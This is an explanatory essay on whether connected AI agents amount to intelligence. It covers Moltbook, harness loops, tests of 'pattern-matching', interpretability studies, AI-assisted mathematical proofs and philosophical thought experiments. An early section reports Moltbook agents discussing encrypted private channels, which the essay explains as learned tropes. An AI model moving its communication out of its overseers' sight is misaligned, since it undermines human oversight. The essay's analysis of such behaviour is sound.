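# Whether connecting AI agents produces intelligence, and what general-purpose autonomy requires

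## Where the dispute began and how connected AI agents work

Language-model agents are programs that use a language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to choose and carry out actions on a computer. Developers can link two or more agents into a multi-agent system, in which one agent reads what another has written. Researchers and commentators disagree about what this linking adds. Some expect a large enough network to become intelligent in a way that none of its agents is. Others see only copies of a trained model repeating behaviour from their training, and think that AI able to do any kind of work unaided will need something that linking cannot supply.

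### Moltbook and the first reactions

The dispute reached the general public through Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site whose rules allow only AI agents to post. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026, and Meta bought it in March. According to Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, Schlicht wanted his agent to do more than answer email, and with its help he coded a site where bots could spend "SPARE TIME with their own kind". Agents were soon posting about consciousness, unpaid labour and a religion of their own, Crustafarianism. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* gives the site's own figures from five days into the project as 1.5 million agents and a little over 124,000 posts. One owner could register any number of agents, so the agent count is a poor guide to how many took part.

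Andrej Karpathy, formerly head of AI at the carmaker Tesla, wrote the best-known expression of the excitement about Moltbook. He called it "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. "Takeoff" usually means a sudden, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability. He added that agents were organising themselves and even discussing how to speak privately. *Welcome to Moltbook*, a long collection of reactions on the forum LessWrong, reproduces his post and a reply from the agent account that had proposed the private channels. The agent said that the encryption would keep out third parties but not its owner, who could read everything it wrote, and that it had worked "with my human every step of the way".

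Karpathy soon conceded that the site was a "dumpster fire", but he maintained a narrower claim, that nobody had previously connected so many capable agents, 150,000 at that point, through a persistent scratchpad they could all read. Each agent had its own data, tools and instructions, and he said the effects of such a network would be hard to foresee. Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compared the site to a demonstration by the Wright brothers in *Import AI 443* (Clark, 2026). The economist Alex Tabarrok went furthest, writing that the emerging superintelligence "isn't a machine, as widely predicted, but a network".

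Neither Clark nor Tabarrok named a task the network had done that a single agent could not have done. The closest examples in *Welcome to Moltbook* are a post with about 22,000 upvotes that warned other agents about malicious add-on files, and a community where agents reported the site's bugs. But a single agent can write a warning or a bug report, and the upvotes don't show that any reader acted on the warning.

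Will Douglas Heaven answered the enthusiasts on 6 February in MIT Technology Review, under the headline "Moltbook was peak AI theater". The article makes two criticisms. The first is that people were directing the agents. *On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai, a firm that develops agent systems for businesses, insists that "nothing happens without explicit human direction". The second criticism came from Vijoy Pandey, who runs Outshift, a division of the networking company Cisco. Pandey described the agents as pattern-matching their way through social media behaviours that their models had learned in training, and concluded more generally that connectivity alone is not intelligence.

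Only Pandey's objection bears on group intelligence, and it applies even to posts that people didn't dictate. If people did dictate the posts, nobody can learn from them what agents do when left alone, and *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that people had driven the most famous stories. But agents produce similar material with very little prompting. Scott Alexander, whose blog Astral Codex Ten published *Best Of Moltbook*, asked a copy of Claude to join in and got comments much like the others.

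Pandey supports agent networks and has a stake in them. Outshift, which The Next Platform's *With Cisco Outshift, Agentic AI Is Teed Up* describes as Cisco's incubator for new technology, builds software for connecting agents. In the white paper *Scaling Out Superintelligence*, from the month Moltbook launched, Pandey (2026) argued that agents with shared goals and knowledge would amount to "distributed superintelligence". Outshift therefore hopes to supply what Pandey says Moltbook lacks, which is a reason to check the claim but not to dismiss it.

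The white paper relies mainly on an analogy with human history. Pandey says that until about 70,000 years ago an invention tended to disappear with its inventor, but then language let people share intentions and build on one another's discoveries. Tabarrok makes nearly the same argument in favor of the network, but places the change in the last few centuries. So Tabarrok, the enthusiast, and Pandey, the critic, agree that connection made humans more capable, but disagree about whether a forum full of posts is the right sort of connection. How far the analogy applies to AI agents depends on what happens inside an agent when it reads another agent's words.

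### How a single agent works

A language model is a program that uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. To write, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. During training, developers adjust the weights so that the predictions fit a very large body of mostly human writing, then adjust them further so that the model follows instructions and completes tasks.

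After that, the weights normally stay fixed. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, points out that the agents on Moltbook ran on finished models, and nothing they read or posted altered those models. Kahn contrasts them with a pair of chatbots that researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech trained in 2017 to haggle over books, hats and balls. Those bots were still learning while they negotiated, and they drifted into a shorthand because it worked and nothing rewarded them for keeping to English. For example, "I i can i i i everything else" meant roughly "I'll have three, and you have everything else".

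A Moltbook agent's request for a private channel has a different explanation, which is that bots are likely to write such things on a forum for bots. The agent's model was trained on science fiction about scheming robots, many Reddit threads in which people ask to talk privately, and no doubt the alarmed press coverage of the 2017 experiment. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, made the same point to Huamani, saying that an agent told to post on Moltbook will write something very like a Reddit comment with AI tropes. Pandey's term "pattern-matching" refers to this kind of output, which takes its form from similar training examples.

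A model by itself only produces text. A program called the harness turns this text into actions by running a loop. Suppose an owner has told an agent to look at Moltbook and join in.

1. The harness assembles a text from the owner's instructions, a description of the available tools, any saved notes and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model takes in this text and writes the next action, for instance a request to fetch the ten newest posts.
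3. The harness, which is ordinary software, carries out the request.
4. The harness adds the result, here the ten posts, to the text.
5. The model takes in the longer text and writes another action, perhaps a comment on one of the posts. The loop continues until the model writes that it has finished or the harness reaches a limit.

Most agents on Moltbook used OpenClaw, a free harness by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. It runs on the owner's own computer and sends text to an outside model such as Claude. It gives the model access to the owner's files and messaging apps, and to "skills", which are folders of written instructions for particular jobs. It also keeps files that describe the agent's character and hold its notes from one session to the next. A timer, which Li calls by its technical name, the "heartbeat", starts the loop at regular intervals without anyone typing anything.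 This does much to make the agents seem to act on their own initiative. The timer prompted Moltbook agents to return to the site about every half hour.

A model's weights hold what it learned in training. At each step, all its information about the current job has to fit in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. The window's contents can strongly affect how an agent behaves. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes an agent whose owner in Indonesia used it to schedule Islamic prayers. On Moltbook, the agent responded from an Islamic perspective to another agent's post. Alexander doubts that the scheduling work had given the agent a religion, but thinks it had given it a distinct personality, at least until its context changed.

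When a job outgrows the context window, the harness has to drop or summarise earlier text, and detail is lost. The second most popular post on Moltbook in its first days, written in Chinese, complained about this. A line that one agent contributed to the scripture of Crustafarianism, "Each session I wake without memory", is a fairly accurate description of how agents work. Between sessions, an agent keeps only what the harness has stored in files.

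### Three ways to connect agents

The simplest way to connect two agents is for one to write a message and the other's harness to place it in that agent's context window. Pandey uses the example of a holiday that needs a flight, a hotel room and a hire car, with a separate agent for each. The airline agent can send the hotel agent an arrival date, and the hotel agent can then search for rooms from that night onward. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is one of several common formats for such messages. Pandey complains in VentureBeat's *AI agents can talk to each other* that these formats only carry messages. The airline agent may find a cheap flight on a day when every hotel by the beach is full, and neither agent is responsible for noticing that the holiday as a whole has failed.

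Agents can also share a memory, meaning a file, database or message board that all of them can read and some can write to. Suppose a sales agent works out how to handle a difficult price negotiation. Pandey writes that in today's companies, that insight usually isn't passed on, and the next agent starts from scratch. If the sales agent records the method in a shared file, a forecasting agent can use it a month later without the two ever exchanging a message. Moltbook is also a shared memory, and Clark called sites like it a giant shared scratchpad. Posts stay up for other agents to read, so themes can spread. Kahn notes that once one bot has posted about robot consciousness, the post enters the context window of every bot that reads and answers it, and prompts more posts on the subject.

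In the remaining arrangement, a coordinator divides a job, hands out the parts and assembles the results. The coordinator can be an agent or an ordinary program. To add a payment page to a website, for example, it might give one agent the page itself, another the link to the bank and a third the tests, then send back whatever fails. A commenter on *Welcome to Moltbook* pointed to Gas Town, in which the programmer Steve Yegge organised copies of the coding agent Claude Code like a human software firm. Moltbook had no common job and nobody dividing up work, so it is weak evidence about what an organised team can do.

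Real systems mix these arrangements, and in all of them text from one agent enters the context window of another. Pandey's white paper proposes protocols that would pass a model's internal numerical state directly to another model, but the agents on Moltbook exchanged only text. Exchanging text doesn't change the models' weights, so whatever a group can do beyond its members' individual abilities has to come from the text they exchange and from how the work is divided and checked.

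People can disagree about how much that could be. *Welcome to Moltbook* observes that the site's agents were mostly instances of one model, Claude Opus 4.5, which supports the view that they were a crowd of copies. Karpathy's point about separate data, tools and instructions supports the opposite view, since two copies of a model with different context windows can have different information. It remains to be shown that pooling this information produces better results than giving all of it to a single agent in one context window.

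### The sceptical argument in premises

Heaven's article and Pandey's remarks suggest a general argument against the idea that connected agents are on the way to general-purpose, autonomous AI. The full argument has four premises.

1. Each agent only matches patterns from its training.
2. Linking agents that only match patterns adds nothing that the single agents lack.
3. General-purpose autonomy, the ability to do any kind of work without human help, requires something more than matching patterns.
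4. Current systems lack that something.

The conclusion is that present-day agents do not amount to general-purpose autonomous AI, no matter how many of them people connect.

A critic does not have to hold all four claims. Pandey asserts the first about the agents on Moltbook but cannot accept the second as a general rule, because the whole argument of *Scaling Out Superintelligence* depends on the second being false for agents with the right kind of connection. "Connectivity alone is not intelligence" is the weaker claim that connecting agents is not sufficient for intelligence, though it might contribute.

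Each premise could be false even if the others are true. The first is false if a single model can do more than match patterns. The second could be false because agents that only match patterns might still catch one another's errors or combine facts that no single agent has. The third is false if general-purpose work requires only pattern-matching that is good enough and covers a wide enough range. The fourth is about machines at a particular date, so it may have been true in February 2026 and false by December.

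The third and fourth premises alone are enough to conclude that today's systems fall short, so evidence that agents reason in novel ways, or that teams beat individuals, would not overturn that conclusion. Such evidence would undermine the forecast that more agents of the same kind cannot close the gap, because that forecast rests on the first two premises. The argument also risks equivocation, because "matching patterns" can mean anything from copying a sentence to applying an abstract rule in a new setting. The first premise is easiest to believe in the broad sense and the third in the narrow one, but the argument is valid only if the phrase means the same thing in both.

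## What "pattern-matching" means and how the charge is tested

The charge that language models only match patterns is older than Moltbook. Its best-known version is in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which described a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data based on how likely they are to occur together, but "without any reference to meaning". The paper called such a system a stochastic parrot, where "stochastic" means governed by chance. By November 2026, people mostly used the phrase as a joke. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) used it ironically in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, and then had to add a note explaining that he was being ironic.

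"Pattern-matching" was never precise enough to test, because it covers at least four different abilities. One is repeating what has been heard, as a parrot does. Another is combining pieces of text, which can produce sentences nobody has written before.

### Four ways to solve one problem

Suppose a model has to work out how many whole eggs are left when a shop receives 3 boxes of 12 eggs and 5 break. The answer is 31, and the model could get there in several ways.

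A model could solve a problem by retrieval, which means repeating an answer that appeared with the problem in its training data. If someone changes the numbers in the problem, the model has no stored answer to repeat.

Template-filling is more flexible. The model has seen many problems in which some boxes arrive and some of the contents break, and it has learned to put the numbers into A × B − C. It can handle new numbers and names, but it has trouble when a sentence adds another step, because the template has no place for that step.

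In recombination, the model has learned separate steps, such as multiplying the number of boxes by the number of items in each, subtracting losses and halving, and can combine them in an order that no training example used. It can solve only the problems that these steps can handle, so if it does arithmetic with memorized products and rules of thumb for small numbers, it will fail on large numbers.

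Finally, the model could run a general procedure, a set of steps that works for every case of a certain kind. In long multiplication, for example, the same few steps work for numbers of any length.

| Version of the problem | Answer | Retrieval | Template-filling | Recombination | General procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 boxes of 12 eggs, 5 break | 31 | right | right | right | right |
| 4 boxes of 15 eggs, 8 break | 52 | wrong | right | right | right |
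| The same, and the shop gives away half the whole eggs | 26 | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| The same again, with 48,317 boxes of 2,906 eggs | 70,204,597 | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |

Real test results are harder to interpret than this table implies. A model can get a wrong answer even if it has the procedure, just as people who know long multiplication sometimes forget to carry, and it can get a right answer without the procedure if the altered problem was also in its training data. A model can also use different methods for different problems. Template-filling explains the Reddit-like posts on Moltbook well, but the same model may use other methods for other tasks.

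### Block's lookup-table machine

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that no test of behaviour could settle such a question. He imagined a machine whose programmers have stored every conversation of up to an hour in which one party responds sensibly to whatever the other types. Each time a judge types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. The judge gets sensible replies for the full hour, but the machine only looks them up, and Block rated its intelligence no higher than a toaster's. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the machine produces it.

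The main reply is that nobody could build the machine. If the judge has just two sensible choices at each word, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible conversations after 300 words, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Daniel Dennett gave a version of this reply in *Can Machines Think?* (1985). Stuart Shieber, in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), calculated the longest conversation a physically possible table could cover and argued that it is too short to count as a test.

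Block replied that he was attacking a definition of intelligence in terms of behaviour, and a definition fails if a counterexample is even conceivable. That seems right, but judging an actual machine requires evidence more than a definition. Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, has up to 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Both numbers are tiny compared with 10⁹⁰, so a model of that size that can cope with whatever a judge types must be using rules that each cover many cases.

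The size argument doesn't show how general the rules are, because a template such as A × B − C is also a rule that covers many cases. Researchers have to alter the problems or look inside the model to tell a template from a procedure.

### Tests that alter the problem

In 2024, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple published *GSM-Symbolic*, the best-known test of this kind. They started from GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems whose questions and answers had long been on the internet. They turned 100 problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 ways. If a model had learned how to solve the problems, the new versions should have been about as easy as the originals. Most of the roughly two dozen models tested did worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

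The effect was small for the best models of the time, and much of it may not have been real. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models*, pointed out that for most of the models the drop was within the range expected from chance. The score of a model that answers 95% of such questions correctly will vary by about two percentage points between sets of 100 by chance alone. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers, which makes the arithmetic harder for anyone.

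*GSM-Symbolic* found stronger evidence of pattern-matching when it added a sentence to each problem that looked relevant but wasn't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell by up to 65%. It fell by 17.5% for o1-preview, then OpenAI's strongest reasoning model, meaning one that writes out long working before it answers. A model that fills in templates would be expected to subtract the small kiwis, because a number near the end of such a problem usually has to be used. Still, o1-preview got most of these problems right, which is hard to explain if it was only filling in templates. The result is now two years old, and the models tested are no longer considered advanced.

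The Apple group's next test made problems longer instead of rewording them. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave reasoning models four puzzles whose size they could increase one step at a time. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks, so 5 disks take 31 moves and 10 take 1,023. The rules and the method stay the same, and the method fits in a few lines. A system that can reliably follow it should have no trouble with a larger stack.

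The models did well with small stacks, but their accuracy fell to zero by about ten disks. As the puzzles neared the point where accuracy collapsed, the models also wrote less working, although they had room for more. Giving them the method in the prompt barely helped. Compared with versions that answered without written working, the reasoning models did better only on medium-sized puzzles. The researchers concluded that such models fail to use explicit algorithms and reason inconsistently from puzzle to puzzle.

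Alex Lawsen answered within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which he wrote with the help of Claude. He made three points:

- The test demanded every move in full. For large stacks this ran into the limit on how much a model may write, and some models wrote that they were stopping to avoid an overlong list.
- In the river-crossing puzzle, which has a boat that carries three people, the versions with six or more pairs of travellers have no solution. The test counted a model as wrong for not solving them.
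- When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, the models wrote one that worked.

Lawsen later explained that his paper had started as a joke and contained mistakes, but its point about the impossible puzzles is correct. The evidence from the program is weaker because textbooks have used the Tower of Hanoi to teach programming for decades, so a model could retrieve the solution.

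Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran the disputed puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when given only solvable versions. For the Tower of Hanoi, the researchers removed the problem of output length by having models produce a few moves at a time, but the models still began to fail at around eight disks. The output limit therefore explains only part of the collapse.

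Occasional errors could explain much of the rest. A solver that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, will complete the 255 moves for 8 disks in about 77% of attempts and the 1,023 moves for 10 disks in about 36%. For 15 disks it will almost never finish. Such a solver has the right procedure but isn't accurate enough to carry it through. Outside checking can make up for this, and a system of many small agents has since completed a version with more than a million moves. The Apple experiment therefore shows that the models of early 2025 were unreliable at running a long procedure, but it can't show that they lacked one.

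### Tracing how a model computes an answer

Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model. The clearest case of a network learning a general procedure comes from a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 comes to 7. They showed it 30% of all possible pairs and kept the rest for testing. At first the network memorized the training pairs and did very badly on the others. After much more training, it got nearly all the others right too.

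The researchers then found that the network had learned to represent each number as an angle and to add by combining the angles, like turning the hand of a clock. They confirmed this by deleting parts of the calculation. Removing the parts that handle the angles ruined the answers, while removing the rest did no harm. Training that only rewards correct predictions can therefore move a network from retrieving answers to computing them. This network has only one narrow skill, though, and a large language model may not learn arithmetic the same way.

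*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The researchers broke the model's internal activity into features, each of which responds to something recognisable, such as numbers ending in 6. They mapped how the features influence one another, then suppressed or swapped some of them to see whether the output changed as the map predicted. To add 36 and 59, the model follows two paths at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92, while the other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in school, which involves carrying the one.

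This is recombination, because the rule for last digits is a small piece of memory that the model can reuse widely. The same features were active when the model predicted the year of a journal volume, though nobody had asked for a sum. The model's account of its own method seems to be a retrieved textbook explanation, so a model's description of how it reasons is poor evidence of whether it is pattern-matching. Nikankin and colleagues reached a similar view of several open models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They found many neurons that each apply a narrow rule, such as responding when the result lies within a certain range, and called the whole a "bag of heuristics".

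Outside arithmetic, Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Texas became active before features for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. A model that had stored the whole question with its answer would have no middle step to replace. However, the team got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and these may be skewed towards simple cases.

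Researchers can also test the charge by tracing a model's answers back to its training data. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis and colleagues estimated which of five million training documents had most influenced two models' answers. The influential documents often contained the answers to factual questions, but usually not to mathematical ones. For mathematical questions, they tended to show the method, in a worked example or code, and one document often influenced the answers to many questions that called for the same method.

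All of this concerns what a model does while it computes a single token. A model can also write out intermediate steps. One that has learned only single-digit products and a few rules for carrying can multiply numbers of any length if it writes down each line and reads it back. Each step is at most recombination, but together the steps form a general procedure. Agents work this way all the time, because the harness returns each result to the context window.

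### Mathematics that nobody had done before

With altered school problems, nobody can be sure what was in the training data. Open problems in mathematics largely avoid this weakness, because a model can't have memorised a solution that no one has published. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, dates the first time a language model resolved a fairly famous problem to May 2026, when OpenAI announced the result.

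That problem was the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns the largest number of pairs among n points on a plane that can lie exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Paul Erdős showed that points in a suitably scaled square grid give slightly more than n such pairs, on the order of n^(1 + c/log log n), where c is a constant. The exponent falls towards 1 as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. Disproving this requires showing that, for some fixed δ above zero, arbitrarily large sets of n points have at least n^(1+δ) such pairs. Nobody had found such sets in 80 years. The Decoder, in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026), credits the disproof to an internal OpenAI model, which could mean one copy or many, and reports that nine outside mathematicians verified it.

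In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns maps that take n complex numbers to n new ones using only polynomials. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches space near each point. The conjecture, as Tao (2026) states it in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, is that if this determinant is the same non-zero constant everywhere, then another polynomial map undoes the first. For instance, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1, and subtracting y² from the first coordinate undoes it. Alpöge's counterexample is a map in three dimensions that meets the condition but has no inverse. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* takes its title from his announcement on X.

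The new result was an explicit object that anyone can check. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked it independently with the proof-checking program Isabelle. They note that Alpöge's announcement credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. This account does not mention a team of agents.

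Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the counterexample. Three polynomials of degree four in three variables have 105 coefficients between them, so even if each could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10⁵⁰ combinations. Retrieval is no better an explanation. A blog post from the same week, *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), describes asking Claude whether mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true before the counterexample appeared. Claude replied that no counterexample had been found and that the problem was still open, because its training data predated the counterexample that Claude itself had found.

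The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is a better case for examining what a new proof consists of. It concerns polynomials whose inputs are bits, each 0 or 1, and whose value always stays between 0 and 1. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the example f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃. The influence of a bit is the change in f when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2 when x₂ is 1 and not at all when x₂ is 0, so its influence is 0.02. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured in 2009 that if such a polynomial varies at all, some bit has a fair amount of influence. The guaranteed amount depends only on the polynomial's degree and how much it varies, not on the number of bits.

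This matters for quantum computers because the chance that a quantum program answers yes after looking at its input T times is a polynomial of this kind, with degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can therefore imitate the program on most inputs. It reads the most influential bit, works out the polynomial that remains, and repeats until no influential bit is left. The polynomial is then nearly constant, so the computer can estimate the chance of a yes. The theorem guarantees that this won't take too many reads, so quantum computers can't have an exponential advantage on yes-or-no questions about random inputs.

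A startup called Physical Superintelligence (PSI) found the proof with a research system that ran instances of an unreleased Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, accepted it. PSI says the proof builds on earlier work by Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang, by David Reimer, and by others. Four researchers who had settled a special case in August read the full proof and wrote that it draws on and extends several lines of work, and that "everything is brought together in a rather magical way".

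This clearly describes recombination, although "extends" suggests that some parts were also new. Mathematicians describe each other's good work the same way. Of the four results, this one can most plausibly be credited to a coordinated system. But it is unclear how much the coordination contributed. Aaronson (2026) writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he doesn't know what role PSI's harness played compared with the model. No one has reported a run in which a single instance had the same computing budget.

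Two other results bear on whether models only rearrange existing parts. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to certain hard problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes text messages from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career. She complained that the paper was nearly unreadable and its citations often irrelevant, but also wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike the codes that specialists had been using. Then on 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the permanent, an algebraic quantity, is much harder to compute than the similar-looking determinant. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that the proofs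 establish different lower bounds on the size of the calculation, exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) for Anthropic and exp(Ω(log^(5/4) n)) for OpenAI. Because the bounds differ, the proofs are unlikely to be copies of one stored text.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is the most famous of these problems and the hardest to interpret. One version concerns prime numbers. If each whole number x had a 1/ln x chance of being prime, there would be about 78,627 primes below a million. The true number is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the gap between the two counts never grows much faster than the square root of the range, which is 1,000 for a range of a million. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude, written as 17 million lines of Lean code.

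The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Volunteers confirmed that the code compiles, that it proves exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis, and that several independent checking programs accept it. Two of those programs come with proofs that they can't accept a false theorem. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a separate check of all 175,187 files found no errors.

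It is much less clear what is new in the proof. Williams thinks it is too long and rough for anyone to say yet whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere. Rubinstein had a 265-page guide ready within two days, but it assumes thirteen intermediate statements without proving them. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). This again sounds like recombination, on a scale that no single person could easily match.

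The model didn't do it alone, either. Torres repeats Quanta's point that Alpöge provided months of expert guidance, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) calls the result amazing but cites this guidance to argue that current AI couldn't have got there by itself. He adds that Claude relied on Lean and on a library of formal mathematics that many people built over years, and that nobody has yet identified a new technique in the proof. He compares the whole thing to the brute force with which the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

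Some of this is persuasive. The Riemann proof is weak evidence of what a model can do without an expert, and the October results are better evidence. The reliance on Lean also matters, because few other kinds of work have a perfect checker. But Lean can only accept or reject an argument, so something else has to produce it. The comparison with Deep Blue doesn't support the charge of pattern-matching either, because Deep Blue won mainly by searching through positions it had not encountered before, which is a general procedure in a narrow field. Marcus's real complaint is that success in mathematics may not carry over to business or medicine, which is a claim about generality rather than pattern-matching.

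The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) also played down the proof in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, borrowing the mathematician Daniel Litt's comparison with the Library of Babel, the imaginary library that holds every possible book. On this view, Alpöge found the book with the proof in it and took it off the shelf. After a reader objected, Persiflage agreed that the wording wrongly suggested a lack of agency, and admitted to not knowing how to judge the achievement. The comparison has the same problem that makes Block's machine impractical. Nearly all the books in such a library are nonsense, so finding the right one is as hard as writing it.

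In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede object that a proof should give people understanding, and that this one doesn't. Many mathematicians share the worry. Aaronson expects them to be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas themselves, which he thinks will probably take years. But whether readers understand an argument is a separate question from how it was produced. The same kind of model produced the Aaronson-Ambainis proof, and researchers understood that one within weeks.

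### Which sense survives

The charge is still plausible only if "pattern-matching" means recombination. Retrieval can't produce a counterexample that no text contained. Template-filling explains the kiwi mistakes of 2024 and much of Moltbook, but there was no template for disproving the Jacobian conjecture. Models can also follow general procedures, especially when they write out their working, though long runs have shown that they easily make mistakes. If that is "only" pattern-matching, then so is a person doing long multiplication.

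If Moshkovitz is right that the Unique Games proof contains a new kind of code, even "recombination" may be too narrow a description of what models do. If recombination does cover everything they do, the first premise of the sceptical argument is true, but it no longer sounds like much of a limitation, because joining known parts in new ways was enough to settle problems that had defeated specialists for decades. Anyone who still holds the third premise, that general-purpose autonomy needs more than pattern-matching, has to name a kind of work for which recombination isn't enough. One candidate is learning in an unfamiliar environment. Mathematics does little to test this, because its rules are fixed and a program can check the answer.

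## What it would mean for a group to be intelligent

Even if every agent only recombines patterns, a group of them might do more. The second premise of the sceptical argument denies this, and people who reject it may be making any of three claims:

- Parts with no intelligence can form an intelligent whole.
- Intelligent parts can form a whole more intelligent than any of them.
- Any linking of parts has this effect, so a network of agents gets smarter simply by growing.

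Much of the excitement about Moltbook depends on the last claim being true, but nearly all the evidence concerns the other two. "Intelligent" here means able to perform well across many kinds of tasks, and collective intelligence is that ability in a group.

### Minds made of mindless parts

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that intelligence can come from unintelligent parts. In the prologue, he proposes that a mind consists of many small processes, each doing something that "needs no mind or thought at all". He called these processes agents, but they are more like short subroutines than language-model agents.

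Minsky's main example, in *The World of Blocks*, is a child building a tower. A process called Builder runs the job, but it can only switch on other processes, such as Find, Get and Move. Builder seems to know how to build towers when watched from outside, but inside there are only switches that turn one another on and off. No part has the knowledge by itself, so Minsky says it depends on how the parts are related. For example, if Find picks a block that is holding up the tower and Grasp takes it, the tower falls even though both did their jobs.

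Minsky also made it a rule to check at every step that none of the parts was itself intelligent. Otherwise the theory would be like the nineteenth-century chess-playing machine that had a person hidden inside.

*Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) traces Minsky's theory to a robot that he, Seymour Papert and their students built at MIT in the late 1960s. The robot copied block structures it saw through cameras, and no single method was good enough even for that. It could rarely make out an object's shape by vision alone, so it also needed knowledge about which objects were likely to be there. Singh warns against picturing Minsky's societies as human communities, because people are general-purpose and Minsky's agents are specialised.

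The warning matters for AI networks because a Moltbook agent is general-purpose too. Minsky's theory fits the inside of a single language model much better, since the model consists of billions of simple, mindless arithmetic operations. In the small network that learned to add on a clock face, researchers could see how such operations combine into a skill. Mindless parts may well be able to form an intelligent whole, but we already need that claim to explain how one model answers one question, so it gives no reason to expect more from two models than from one.

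### The nation of China

Ned Block, who invented the lookup-table machine, tested the idea on a much larger society in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978). He imagined giving a billion people in China two-way radios and a few simple rules about when to send each signal. The radios connect them to one another and to an artificial body, which supplies signals from its eyes and ears and moves its limbs in response. For an hour, the people's signals go through the same steps as one person's mental processes.

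Block was attacking functionalism, the view that having a mind depends only on the roles that internal states play, whatever they are made of. If functionalism is right, the nation has whatever mental states the copied person has. Block strongly doubted that the nation would feel anything, such as pain if someone pinched the artificial body. The usual reply is that a brain described cell by cell seems just as unlikely to feel anything.

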